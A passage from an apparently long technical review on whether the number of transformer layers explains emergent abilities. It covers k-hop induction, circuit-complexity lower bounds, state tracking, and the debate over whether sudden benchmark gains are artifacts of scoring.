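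A better test is to train a model specifically on long chains and see how many steps it can handle. *SanSi* (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a released model with four billion parameters. In one of its two tasks, five people swap objects in pairs and the model has to say who ends up with a particular object. The training examples had up to eight dependent steps. The researchers counted a model as handling a given number of steps if it was at least 75 percent accurate at that number and every smaller one. Qwen3.5-4B handled three steps on both tasks in a single forward pass.

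Three steps is very few for a model of that size, although the retrieval formulas don't apply exactly to these tasks, which aren't retrieval. A model with a third as many parameters got further when it ran its layers repeatedly, which suggests that Qwen3.5-4B was limited by how much computation it could do in sequence, not by its parameter count. This is the strongest support for the reply, because the practical limit falls at a chain length that ordinary questions might reach. A different training method might still let the same layers do more.

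Training can also fail on problems that need far fewer layers than the model has. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a very simple two-hop problem. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three stated that one person was born in the same year as another, and the seventh asked for one person's birth year. No model reliably beat the 33.3 percent expected from guessing when it had to answer without intermediate steps. The largest runs showed the first signs of the ability, but most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

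Two hops require three layers under Tian and colleagues' rules, and a typical model of this size has enough layers even if each hop takes several. The large models that Muşat tested in 2024 followed chains of five hops. Differences in training, or in aspects of size other than depth, are a more plausible explanation for this gap than a shortage of layers.

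## Multi-hop lookup and other tasks with proven depth requirements

The k-hop induction heads task is closely related to the retrieval problem but easier to compare with standard transformers. It repeats the induction heads lookup k times. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, who also proved the one-layer bound for induction heads, defined the task in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024).

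Their example is the string "baebcabebdea", which ends in "a". The most recent earlier "a" is at position 6 and the token after it is "b", so the answer for one hop is "b". The second hop starts from that "b", at position 7. The most recent "b" before it is at position 4 and the token after that is "c", so the answer for two hops is "c". A third hop would need an earlier "c", but there is none, so the correct output is a blank.

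### Doubling the reach with each layer

A transformer can take all these hops without spending a layer on each one:

1. The first two layers form an induction head, with which every position completes one hop. It stores where the hop landed and which token is there.
2. In the third layer, every position attends to the place where its first hop landed and copies the result stored there. It now knows where two hops lead.
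3. In the fourth layer, every position attends to the place two hops away and copies the result stored there, which gives four hops.

Each further layer doubles the reach, so L layers reach 2^(L−2) hops. One attention head per layer is enough, and the width doesn't have to grow with the length of the text. When the number of hops isn't a power of two, the model combines jumps of different lengths.

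The reach doubles here, whereas it could triple in the graph connectivity result, because every hop leads to an earlier position and a position can attend only to earlier positions. A position can therefore collect information from further along its chain, but never from the part of the chain that leads up to it.

Sanford and colleagues state that log2(k) + 2 layers, with the logarithm rounded down, are enough to follow k hops. By that formula, L layers could follow 2^(L−1) − 1 hops, which Tian and colleagues' rules also always allow in the retrieval problem. But the proof, as posted in February 2024, mistakenly counts one of the jumps as twice its real length. With that corrected, the same steps require the logarithm to be rounded up. For three hops, for example, the formula gives three layers, but the third layer in the proof reaches only the second hop. A better circuit might still avoid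 the extra layer, since Tian and colleagues found a way to follow three hops with three layers.

### What trained models could do

The same paper reports an experiment with small models with the GPT-2 architecture, two to six layers, and 0.4 to 4.8 million parameters. The texts were 100 tokens long and used an alphabet of four symbols. Each model trained on a random mixture of tasks from zero to 16 hops, and each text began with the number of hops. The table compares the two versions of the formula with the results for models of width 128.

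| Layers | Hops allowed, rounding down | Hops allowed, rounding up | Hops that trained models did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 31 | 16 | 16 (the most tested) |

The trained models match the corrected formula at every depth. The paper's appendix states that the results match the original formula exactly, but its figures contradict this. For example, the three-layer model's error was at most 1 percent at one and two hops but rose rapidly from three hops on.

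The attention patterns suggest that the models learned to double their reach. When a six-layer model followed 16 hops, heads in layers two to six attended to positions one, one, two, three and eight hops away. A four-layer model given the same task completed the first hop in its second layer, but none of its later heads followed the chain clearly, and it got 61 percent of tokens wrong.

Width could partly replace depth in these models. Doubling both the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, but it added far more parameters. A four-layer model of width 256 has 3.2 million parameters, while a five-layer model of width 128 has 1.0 million. Sanford and colleagues suspect that width was so useful because the texts were short and the alphabet small. Even the narrower models had a width greater than the number of tokens in the text.

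Extra layers also helped when a model already had enough for the task. With only 1,000 training sequences, a six-layer model did much better at three hops than a four-layer model, though four layers are enough. The six-layer model made one hop in each of its last three layers instead of learning to double its reach. So when a deeper model has an ability that a shallower one lacks, this doesn't prove that a depth threshold lies between them.

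### Why fewer layers are probably not enough

The construction shows that depth proportional to log k is sufficient. To argue that it is also necessary, Sanford and colleagues compare transformers with Massively Parallel Computation (MPC), a theoretical model of large computer clusters. In MPC, many machines share an input too big for any one of them. In each round, every machine computes any function of its own data and then exchanges a limited amount of data with the others. Such a cluster can simulate a transformer using a fixed number of rounds per layer.

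The argument then uses a problem that seems to require many rounds. The cluster receives a list of connections between n points and must decide whether they form one large ring or two rings of half the size. Any short stretch of a ring looks the same in both cases. Known methods join short stretches into longer ones and need about log n rounds. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is that no method can solve the problem in substantially fewer.

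A cluster can turn such a list into a text in a fixed number of rounds, so that the k-hop answer shows whether there is one ring or two. If a very shallow transformer could solve the k-hop task, the cluster could simulate it and solve the ring problem faster than the conjecture allows. The number of layers must therefore grow at least in proportion to log k, provided that width times the number of heads stays well below k.

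This lower bound is looser than the construction. It doesn't specify the constant in front of log k, so it doesn't determine whether 16 hops require six layers or three. The trained models were also too wide for the bound to apply. The sharp thresholds in the table therefore come from the experiment, and the theorem supports only the general pattern.

The required depth also depends on the architecture. Sanford and colleagues prove that recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, need at least k layers for k hops unless they are very wide. The same applies to Mamba, a newer design that works similarly.

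For large language models, k-hop induction has the same limitation as the retrieval problem. By the corrected formula, 32 layers are enough for 2^30 hops (more than a billion), so this task cannot distinguish one large model from another.

### Thresholds that need no conjecture

Chen and Zou, who found thresholds at two and possibly three layers, designed four tasks of increasing difficulty:

- **Memorization.** The model assigns each of a fixed set of sequences to its label.
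- **Reasoning.** The model reads pairs of questions and answers and repeats the answer to one of the questions.
- **Generalization.** The model recognises an abstract pattern, so that "red blue red" and "cat dog cat" receive the same label, including for words in new combinations.
- **Contextual generalization.** The questions in the second task become patterns, and the model has to find the answer that belongs to the matching pattern.

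The second and third tasks have a proven threshold at two layers, and the fourth "may need" three. Chen and Zou's model omits the small feedforward network at each position, and its width exceeds the length of the input. The thresholds therefore come from the limits of what attention alone can compute, not from too little width, as in Sanford and colleagues' theorems. Chen and Zou relate their results to emergent abilities, but every language model of interest has more than three layers.

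*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu, 2025) proves a lower bound on width for transformers of any fixed depth L. The task is to apply L functions in sequence, each to the result of the one before, with the functions listed in the text as lookup tables. A transformer with L layers, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, needs a width that grows as a power of the text length. With L + 1 layers, an exponentially smaller model is enough. This was the first lower bound for transformers with several layers that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

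The task requires about one layer per step, rather than one per doubling of the number of steps, so this kind of threshold could separate a 32-layer model from a 40-layer one. The theorem establishes that each additional layer adds some capability, but the power of n in its width bound shrinks as the number of layers grows. For models with dozens of layers and texts of realistic length, the minimum width it guarantees is too small to show that any existing model is too shallow for a task.

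Andy Yang, Michaël Cadilhac and David Chiang proved another unconditional result in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025). C-RASP is a simple programming language whose programs translate directly into transformers. As Altabaa and colleagues explain, a C-RASP program can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. A program's depth is the number of counts that build on one another.

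A program that accepts only strings in which every "a" comes before every "b" must accept "aabb" and reject "abab". With one level of counting, it can determine only that each string has two of each letter and ends in "b", so it can't tell them apart. With two levels, it can first count the "b"s up to each position and then count the "a"s that have at least one "b" before them. There are none in "aabb" and one in "abab".

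Recognizing strings with more alternating blocks of "a"s and "b"s eventually requires more levels. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang prove that for any depth, there is a task that only deeper programs can do. They also prove that C-RASP programs with a given number of levels are equivalent to transformers with the same number of layers, if the transformers round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. In their experiments, the theory predicted how many layers small transformers needed to handle strings longer than those in training.

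However, C-RASP is restricted to counting, so it cannot efficiently look up an item by its content, which ordinary attention does best. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for one family of lookup tasks, the size of a C-RASP program must grow exponentially with the size of the key, while the width of a single attention head only has to grow in proportion to the key size. A depth threshold proved for C-RASP may therefore not hold for a transformer that makes full use of its attention.

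### Tracking a changing state

For the tasks so far, either the depth threshold is far below the depth of large models or the theorems are too weak to apply to such models. The regular languages that Merrill and Sabharwal studied are a better candidate. In their experiment, each token represented one of 60 rearrangements of five objects, and after every token the model had to give the combined result of all the rearrangements so far.

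The obvious method is to apply the rearrangements one at a time, but a transformer can combine them in pairs. Eight rearrangements become four, then two, then one, in three rounds. The order has to stay the same, but it doesn't matter which neighbours the model combines first. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can recognise any regular language over strings of up to n tokens with

4 × log2(n) + 5 layers,

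where the logarithm is rounded up. By this formula, 29 layers are enough for 64 tokens and 33 layers for 128. A model with 32 layers can therefore certainly handle 64 tokens and one with 80 layers 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives larger figures, 107 and 440,000, because it leaves out the rounding.)

Merrill and Sabharwal then measured what transformers learn in practice. They trained models on 100 million sequences of rearrangements and recorded the longest stretch over which accuracy stayed at 95 percent or more, keeping the best of several runs. For models of width 512 with between 6 and 24 layers, the results fit the line

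layers = 4.8 × log2(n) − 15.8

with an r² of 0.93, which means that the line accounts for 93 percent of the variation. Six layers correspond to about 23 tokens and 24 layers to about 310. Each doubling of the length costs roughly five layers.

Width was a poor substitute for depth. In six-layer models with widths from 128 to 1,024, each doubling of the width added only about seven tokens. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of about 2^49, or more than 500 trillion, to match a 24-layer model of width 512. The fit used only four widths, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it illustrates why the definition of a depth threshold specifies a reasonable width.

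This is the most favourable case so far for the proposal that depth explains emergence. Extending the fitted line to larger models gives an achievable length of about 1,000 tokens for 32 layers and 3,200 for 40. A test that required tracking 2,000 rearrangements would separate the two models, even if neither wasted any layers. But ordinary text rarely requires nearly that many dependent updates to one set of objects. And if a test contained problems of many different lengths, the score would improve gradually instead of jumping, because each added layer would raise the achievable length by only about 15 percent.

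The result also weakens the best evidence that large models have too few layers for short problems. Qwen3.5-4B could follow only three swaps among five people in one forward pass. A six-layer model trained from scratch on a similar problem managed more than 20 steps. Qwen3.5-4B also had to read names and sentences, but it has many more layers, so its training probably explains more of the difference than its depth does.

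Merrill and Sabharwal's other task, graph connectivity, has a similar construction. The model first records which points are directly connected. It then repeatedly checks, for every pair of points, whether some third point links them, and each round doubles the length of the paths it can detect. Each doubling takes two layers, and preparation and reading out the answer take another 18, so a 32-layer transformer can handle 128 points. However, the construction needs n^3 blank tokens as working space for n points, or about two million for 128 points, and some of its attention heads must look ahead in the text. The proof shows what layers can do in principle, and ordinary language models are unlikely to work this way.

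Some tasks probably require much more depth than this. Merrill and Sabharwal note that, assuming another standard conjecture, even transformers whose depth grows with log n shouldn't be able to evaluate an arbitrary logic circuit described in the text. Such tasks could have high thresholds on fairly short inputs, but nobody has measured the thresholds.

### Which results depend on unproven conjectures

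The constructions above don't depend on any conjectures, and neither do the lower bounds by Chen, Peng and Wu and by Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, or the earlier bound for one-layer models. The other important lower bounds depend on conjectures.

Merrill and Sabharwal's argument uses circuit complexity, which studies how large and how deep a network of simple logic gates must be to solve a problem. TC0 is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates can check whether a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, even if its width grows polynomially with the input length.

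The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits of simpler gates can solve with depth that grows with log n. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe the reverse is false, a conjecture written as TC0 ≠ NC1. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1, so if a fixed-depth circuit of the permitted size could do it, the two classes would be the same. The task therefore needs growing depth if and only if the conjecture is true.

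The lower bound for graph connectivity is somewhat safer. Deciding whether one node in a directed graph can reach another is among the hardest problems in NL, a class that contains NC1 and may be larger. This problem could therefore lie outside TC0 even if TC0 and NC1 were equal.

The k-hop lower bound depends on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which also looks hard to prove. Altabaa and colleagues point out that MPC clusters can solve every problem in NC1 in a fixed number of rounds. A proof that the one-versus-two-cycle problem takes a growing number of rounds would therefore show that it lies outside NC1, and nobody has proved such a separation for a problem this simple.

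In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues still treated TC0 ≠ NC1 as an assumption, and some of their predictions that graph tasks are hard depended on conjectures of this kind. Any claim that such a conjecture is open should now be dated, because AI systems are settling old problems quickly. In a blog post of 25 November, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. He also reports that OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the best possible algorithm can be, is exactly 9/4. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that it was 2, so expert agreement does not guarantee that a conjecture is true. Neither result settles the conjectures used here.

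If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the proof of the threshold would fail, but the threshold might still exist. TC0 is only an upper limit on what fixed-depth transformers can do, so a task that a shallow circuit can solve may still be beyond a shallow transformer of ordinary size. The relation between layers and sequence length would also still hold, since it was measured in trained models.

### Testing seven theories against trained models

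The theorems describe transformers under various simplifications, and Altabaa and colleagues tested how well those simplifications hold. They worked out whether each task should be easy or hard for a transformer under each of seven theories, then trained four-layer models of width 256 on inputs of growing size. They counted a task as easy if, at the largest size, at least one run scored within 10 percent of perfect after adjusting for guessing. The table lists how often each theory's predictions matched the results on 19 tasks.

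| Theory | How it represents a transformer | "Hard" predictions that were right | "Easy" predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head attends to exactly one position | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| AC0 | A fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| TC0 | The same, with threshold gates added | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| C-RASP | A program that counts earlier tokens | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 |
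| MPC | Machines that exchange messages in rounds | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | A limited flow of information from earlier to later text | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| Sensitivity | A learner that struggles if changing one bit often changes the answer | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 |

Overall, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right (85 percent), compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones (57 percent). Part of this gap exists because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard, so labeling every task hard would have been right 58 percent of the time. "Hard" predictions still beat that baseline by 27 points, while "easy" predictions beat their baseline of 42 percent by only 15.

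TC0 and MPC, which both underlie important results on depth, have the weakest record when predicting that a task is easy. Each allows more computation than a real transformer has. MPC lets every machine compute anything from its own data, just as Sanford and colleagues let each position apply any function between attention steps. Their impossibility results should therefore carry over to real transformers, but a real transformer may still fail at a task that is possible under these theories.

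C-RASP's predictions matched the most results, 16 of 19, but not always for the right reason. C-RASP cannot look tokens up by content, so it classes k-hop induction as hard for every k. Yet the trained models learned the one-hop version at every size. In a separate test, Altabaa and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 32 tokens, and 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding also worked at 256 tokens. The prediction that two and three hops would be hard was therefore correct, but an inability to look tokens up by content can't be the reason.

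The failures at two and three hops look like training problems. Altabaa and colleagues' four-layer models managed two hops only on the shortest inputs, of eight tokens, and never managed three. Sanford and colleagues' four-layer models, which were only half as wide, followed four hops in texts of 100 tokens. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the difference, because Sanford and colleagues got nearly the same results with 3,000 training sequences as with an unlimited supply, while Altabaa and colleagues trained on up to 65,536. The difference more likely arose because Sanford and colleagues trained each model on all numbers of hops together, so it could build longer chains on the shorter ones it had already learned.

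Other failures also had more to do with training than with expressivity. On parity, even with eight-bit inputs and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data stayed between 49.7 and 59.1 percent, close to chance. Models learned whether a particular connection appeared in a list only when they had to answer for every connection instead of just one. In binary addition, accuracy varied widely between seeds and was still improving with more data at the largest sizes.

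In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on continuing number sequences in which each term depends on the two before it and some terms are hidden. Two-layer models of width 1,024 struggled when up to eight terms in a row were missing. Adding layers solved the problem, but so did widening the two-layer models, because a wide model can store several equivalent formulas and use one that doesn't need the missing terms. For example, if each term is the sum of the previous two, the ninth term equals twice the seventh plus the sixth, so the model can compute it without the eighth.

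In another version of the task, the model had to work out from the sequence which of several rules applied. Chen and colleagues trained models of various depths and widths on four rules at once, and none learned all four. When they introduced the rules one at a time, a two-layer model succeeded.

Large language models can also fail these tasks, even when they have many more layers than the tasks require. Altabaa and colleagues tested five released models on their tasks, giving them a description and three solved examples but not letting them write out any reasoning. With inputs of 128 tokens, none came within 10 percent of a perfect score on one-hop induction, which a two-layer transformer can learn. Since depth can't be the obstacle there, a large model's low score on a harder lookup task is poor evidence that it has too few layers.

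## Sudden gains on benchmark tasks and the dispute over measurement

Depth thresholds can explain emergent abilities only if those abilities really appear suddenly. Most of the evidence for this comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and researchers disagree about how much of the suddenness is due to how answers are scored.

### The curves of 2022

The usual example is multi-digit arithmetic in GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes. Wei and colleagues list one jump in three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters and another in four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion, the largest size. GPT-3 has no version between those two sizes, so the second ability could have appeared anywhere in that thirteenfold range.

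Other models showed similar jumps at different sizes. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, includes an arithmetic test on which Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The size needed also varied between models. Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion had not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or a different way of encoding digits may have helped.

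When Wei and colleagues classified 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, tasks with many steps were not prominent among the emergent ones. One would expect them to be if smaller models had failed for lack of layers. The categories with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding, while arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares. On MMLU, scores improved most in the humanities and social sciences between the second-largest and largest models, and least in science and mathematics.

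This is only weak evidence against depth thresholds, because a task's label is a poor guide to how many sequential steps a model needs. Many tasks labelled "multi-step" were also too hard for every model, so they might have thresholds that none of the models reached.

### How scoring can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how the tasks are scored. Suppose an answer has five digits, each a single token, and the model gets each digit right independently with probability p. A test that accepts only a perfect answer then gives credit with probability p^5.

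| Probability that each digit is right | Loss per digit | Expected wrong digits | Probability of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% |

A model that gets half the digits right looks almost incapable of addition. By the time it gets 95 percent right, it seems to have acquired the skill, although its per-digit accuracy has improved steadily.

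To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token follows a power law, (c/N)^a, where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants. The probability of a correct token is then exp(−(c/N)^a), and for an answer of k tokens:

probability of a perfect answer = exp(−k × (c/N)^a)

Longer answers therefore need larger models. If the exponent a is 0.35, roughly its value in the Chinchilla formula, a five-digit answer requires 4.3 times as many parameters as a three-digit answer for the same accuracy. If three-digit answers become reliable at 13 billion parameters, five-digit answers should become reliable at about 56 billion. The next GPT-3 model above that size has 175 billion. The exponent for arithmetic may well differ from the one for general text, but the formula can still produce something close to the published pattern without a threshold.

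Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, which makes a weak ability look absent.

### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four versions of GPT-3 with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they scored the outputs by exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew. The same outputs improved steadily with model size when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer. A larger test set also showed that every model beat chance even on exact match, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

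This is good evidence that exact match exaggerated the jump in arithmetic, but weaker evidence that there was no abrupt improvement. Only four models cover a 500-fold range of sizes, so a sudden improvement between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters would look like an ordinary segment of the curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that at most five of the 39 metrics used in BIG-Bench showed any sign of emergence. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in a list hand-labelled by Jason Wei were measured by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That share would be more informative if we knew how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. LaMDA's jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

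They then deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. Transformers that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when success required classifying several images in a row correctly.

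These experiments show that the scoring method alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2022. They rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an answer's wording with a reference text, and the jumps remained. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that slight changes in the error per token also produce sharp changes in BLEU and ROUGE, so that check was less informative than it seemed.

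### Counting very rare successes

People who use a model for arithmetic want correct sums, and a smooth edit-distance curve for individual digits doesn't show when the model will produce them. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps the strict score and measures it more finely. Its method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until it succeeds, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The number of successes divided by the number of attempts estimates the success rate.

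Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the rate rose steadily with size. On three tasks, it closely followed the same kind of formula as Schaeffer and colleagues' model. Using the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues predicted that the largest model would succeed in 5.987 percent of attempts on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The actual rate was 5.990 percent. Their prediction was less accurate for Emoji Movie, a task researchers often cite as emergent, in which a model names the film that a row of emojis represents. They predicted 0.31 percent, and the actual rate was 0.26 percent.

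However, a model's rare correct answers may come from guessing rather than from a weak form of the ability. The sum of two four-digit numbers has about 18,000 possible values, so a model that knows only this range will guess correctly about once in 18,000 attempts. If it also works out the last digit, which takes no carrying, it will succeed ten times as often. The success rate can therefore rise smoothly as the model's guesses improve, and the model could still learn the full method of addition suddenly afterwards.

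Some tasks did not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues examined eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five, performance improved faster and faster relative to the formula as model size increased. They call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues prove that combining several steps does not produce such acceleration if success at each step follows the formula. The growth in overall success slows down relative to the formula, because the hardest step increasingly determines the overall rate. They suggest that the acceleration occurs because a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and a better one becomes dominant as the model grows. A curve based on two mechanisms fits the data well, though they describe their test of this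 idea as superficial. Their proof doesn't rule out depth thresholds, because a step that is impossible below a certain depth would not follow the formula.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how long they were trained.

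On eight benchmarks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The turning point was the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

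Each of the three models started at chance and improved later in the same training run, so added layers cannot have triggered the gains. Training length also mattered at a fixed size. Models with up to 6 billion parameters stayed near chance on these benchmarks when trained on no more than 500 billion tokens, but the 6-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens passed the turning point.

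Du and colleagues also checked whether the scoring caused the turning point. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gives to the correct option, and the turning point remained. The Brier score improved before that point, but it can improve without the model getting better at identifying the correct option. The score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. With four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, because it scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. A model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75, even though it also does no better than chance. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the Brier score got no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the turning point.

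The smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA may partly reflect the same effect. Wei and colleagues had seen something like it in LaMDA on three multiple-choice tasks. As the models grew, the loss on the correct answers fell while accuracy stayed near chance, but the loss on the wrong answers also fell because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at the size where accuracy rose. On three tasks where LaMDA had to write out its answer, including one in modified arithmetic, the loss fell gradually at first, then its slope changed visibly at the size where exact match jumped.

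In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) scored 56 language models using only the probability of the correct option relative to the other options. Performance improved smoothly on a set of Persian multiple-choice questions but still rose sharply on MMLU and the BIG-Bench arithmetic test.

One explanation for sudden gains is that a flat average can hide opposite trends. When questions were sorted by how badly models below the point of emergence did on them, performance on the hardest questions got worse with model size before it got better. On the easiest questions, it improved, declined and then improved again. The decline on hard questions and the early improvement on easy ones roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began to rise again.

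One of the hard MMLU questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave a probability of 29 percent to an answer that would be right without the "doesn't" and 18 percent to the correct one. As models learn more physics, they may become more confident in the wrong answer until they also learn to handle the negation.

Sorting questions by the smaller models' mistakes guarantees that those models will score poorly on the hard group, so part of the contrast comes from the method. The sorting doesn't guarantee that performance will decline with size, and a depth threshold would not obviously produce such a decline either. A model with too few layers should stay near chance on a question, while a model that has learned a misleading shortcut can score below chance.

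Two broader reviews reach similar conclusions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that the scoring method explains some reported sudden gains but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also cites results that split into two groups across random seeds.

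### How well benchmark scores can be predicted

Wei and colleagues' definition also implies that nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. Later attempts to forecast benchmark scores have had mixed success. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39 percent) as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, varied erratically, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

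The pattern also depended on experimental details. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in another. The studies differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. An irregular curve is therefore not a fixed property of the task, though one would expect it to be if it simply reflected a minimum number of layers.

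Loss on ordinary web text is a poor guide to benchmark performance when models come from different developers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how 18 reasoning models from six families would rank on six difficult benchmarks. Ranking the models by this loss gave an average correlation of only 0.36 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This limits how far a threshold in loss applies, but it doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, whose models shared the same training text and basic architecture.

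Patel and colleagues did better by showing each model an expert's written solution and measuring how well the model predicted its individual tokens. Combining several such measures raised the correlation to 0.81. Their forecasts of a model's accuracy from early in its training had about half the error of methods based on loss or compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to extrapolate from earlier scores and token-level losses. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve.

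Forecasting is hardest when all the small models score zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made benchmark problems easier by giving models part of the solution. They tested Delphi, a series of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Without help, the models scored near zero until their training compute reached 10^22 operations. When the researchers revealed a random half of the words in a worked solution, every model trained with at least about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7 percent. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help and compute.

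This regularity made the jump predictable. The most accurate method used help from a stronger model that could see the solution and influenced each token the tested model produced. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a joint curve for help and compute to models trained with at most 10^20 operations. They forecast the unaided score of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 percentage points of its actual 25.9 percent. A curve fitted only to unaided scores was 13 points too low. Across GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

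Much smaller models were enough to forecast the largest Delphi model's performance on GSM8K, which probably would not have worked if that model had succeeded only because it passed a depth threshold. But GSM8K mixes easy and hard problems, and models can write out their steps, which reduces the number of layers they need. Performance on a different task might be less predictable.

### Whether minimum-layer tasks refute the mirage view

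Muşat considers his retrieval problem "a very strong counterargument" to Schaeffer and colleagues, because a transformer with too few layers cannot solve it, however its answers are scored. But they argued only that scoring explains many published jumps. His result refutes a stronger claim they never made, that every emergent ability comes from the choice of score. Because his theorem is about a different task, it doesn't show whether scoring explains the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic.

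The theorem suggests a test. If a task has a strict depth threshold, performance should jump even under a continuous score. Suppose that, as in Sanford and colleagues' experiment, a model needs two layers to follow one hop, three layers for two hops, four layers for four hops, five layers for eight hops and six layers for 16 hops. Suppose also that the model is always right when it has enough layers, and otherwise gives each of four possible answers a probability of 25 percent. The table compares a test that contains only 16-hop questions with one that contains equal numbers of questions from one to 16 hops.

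| Layers | Accuracy, 16 hops only | Loss, 16 hops only | Accuracy, mixed test | Loss, mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1.39 | 30% | 1.30 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.39 | 34% | 1.21 |
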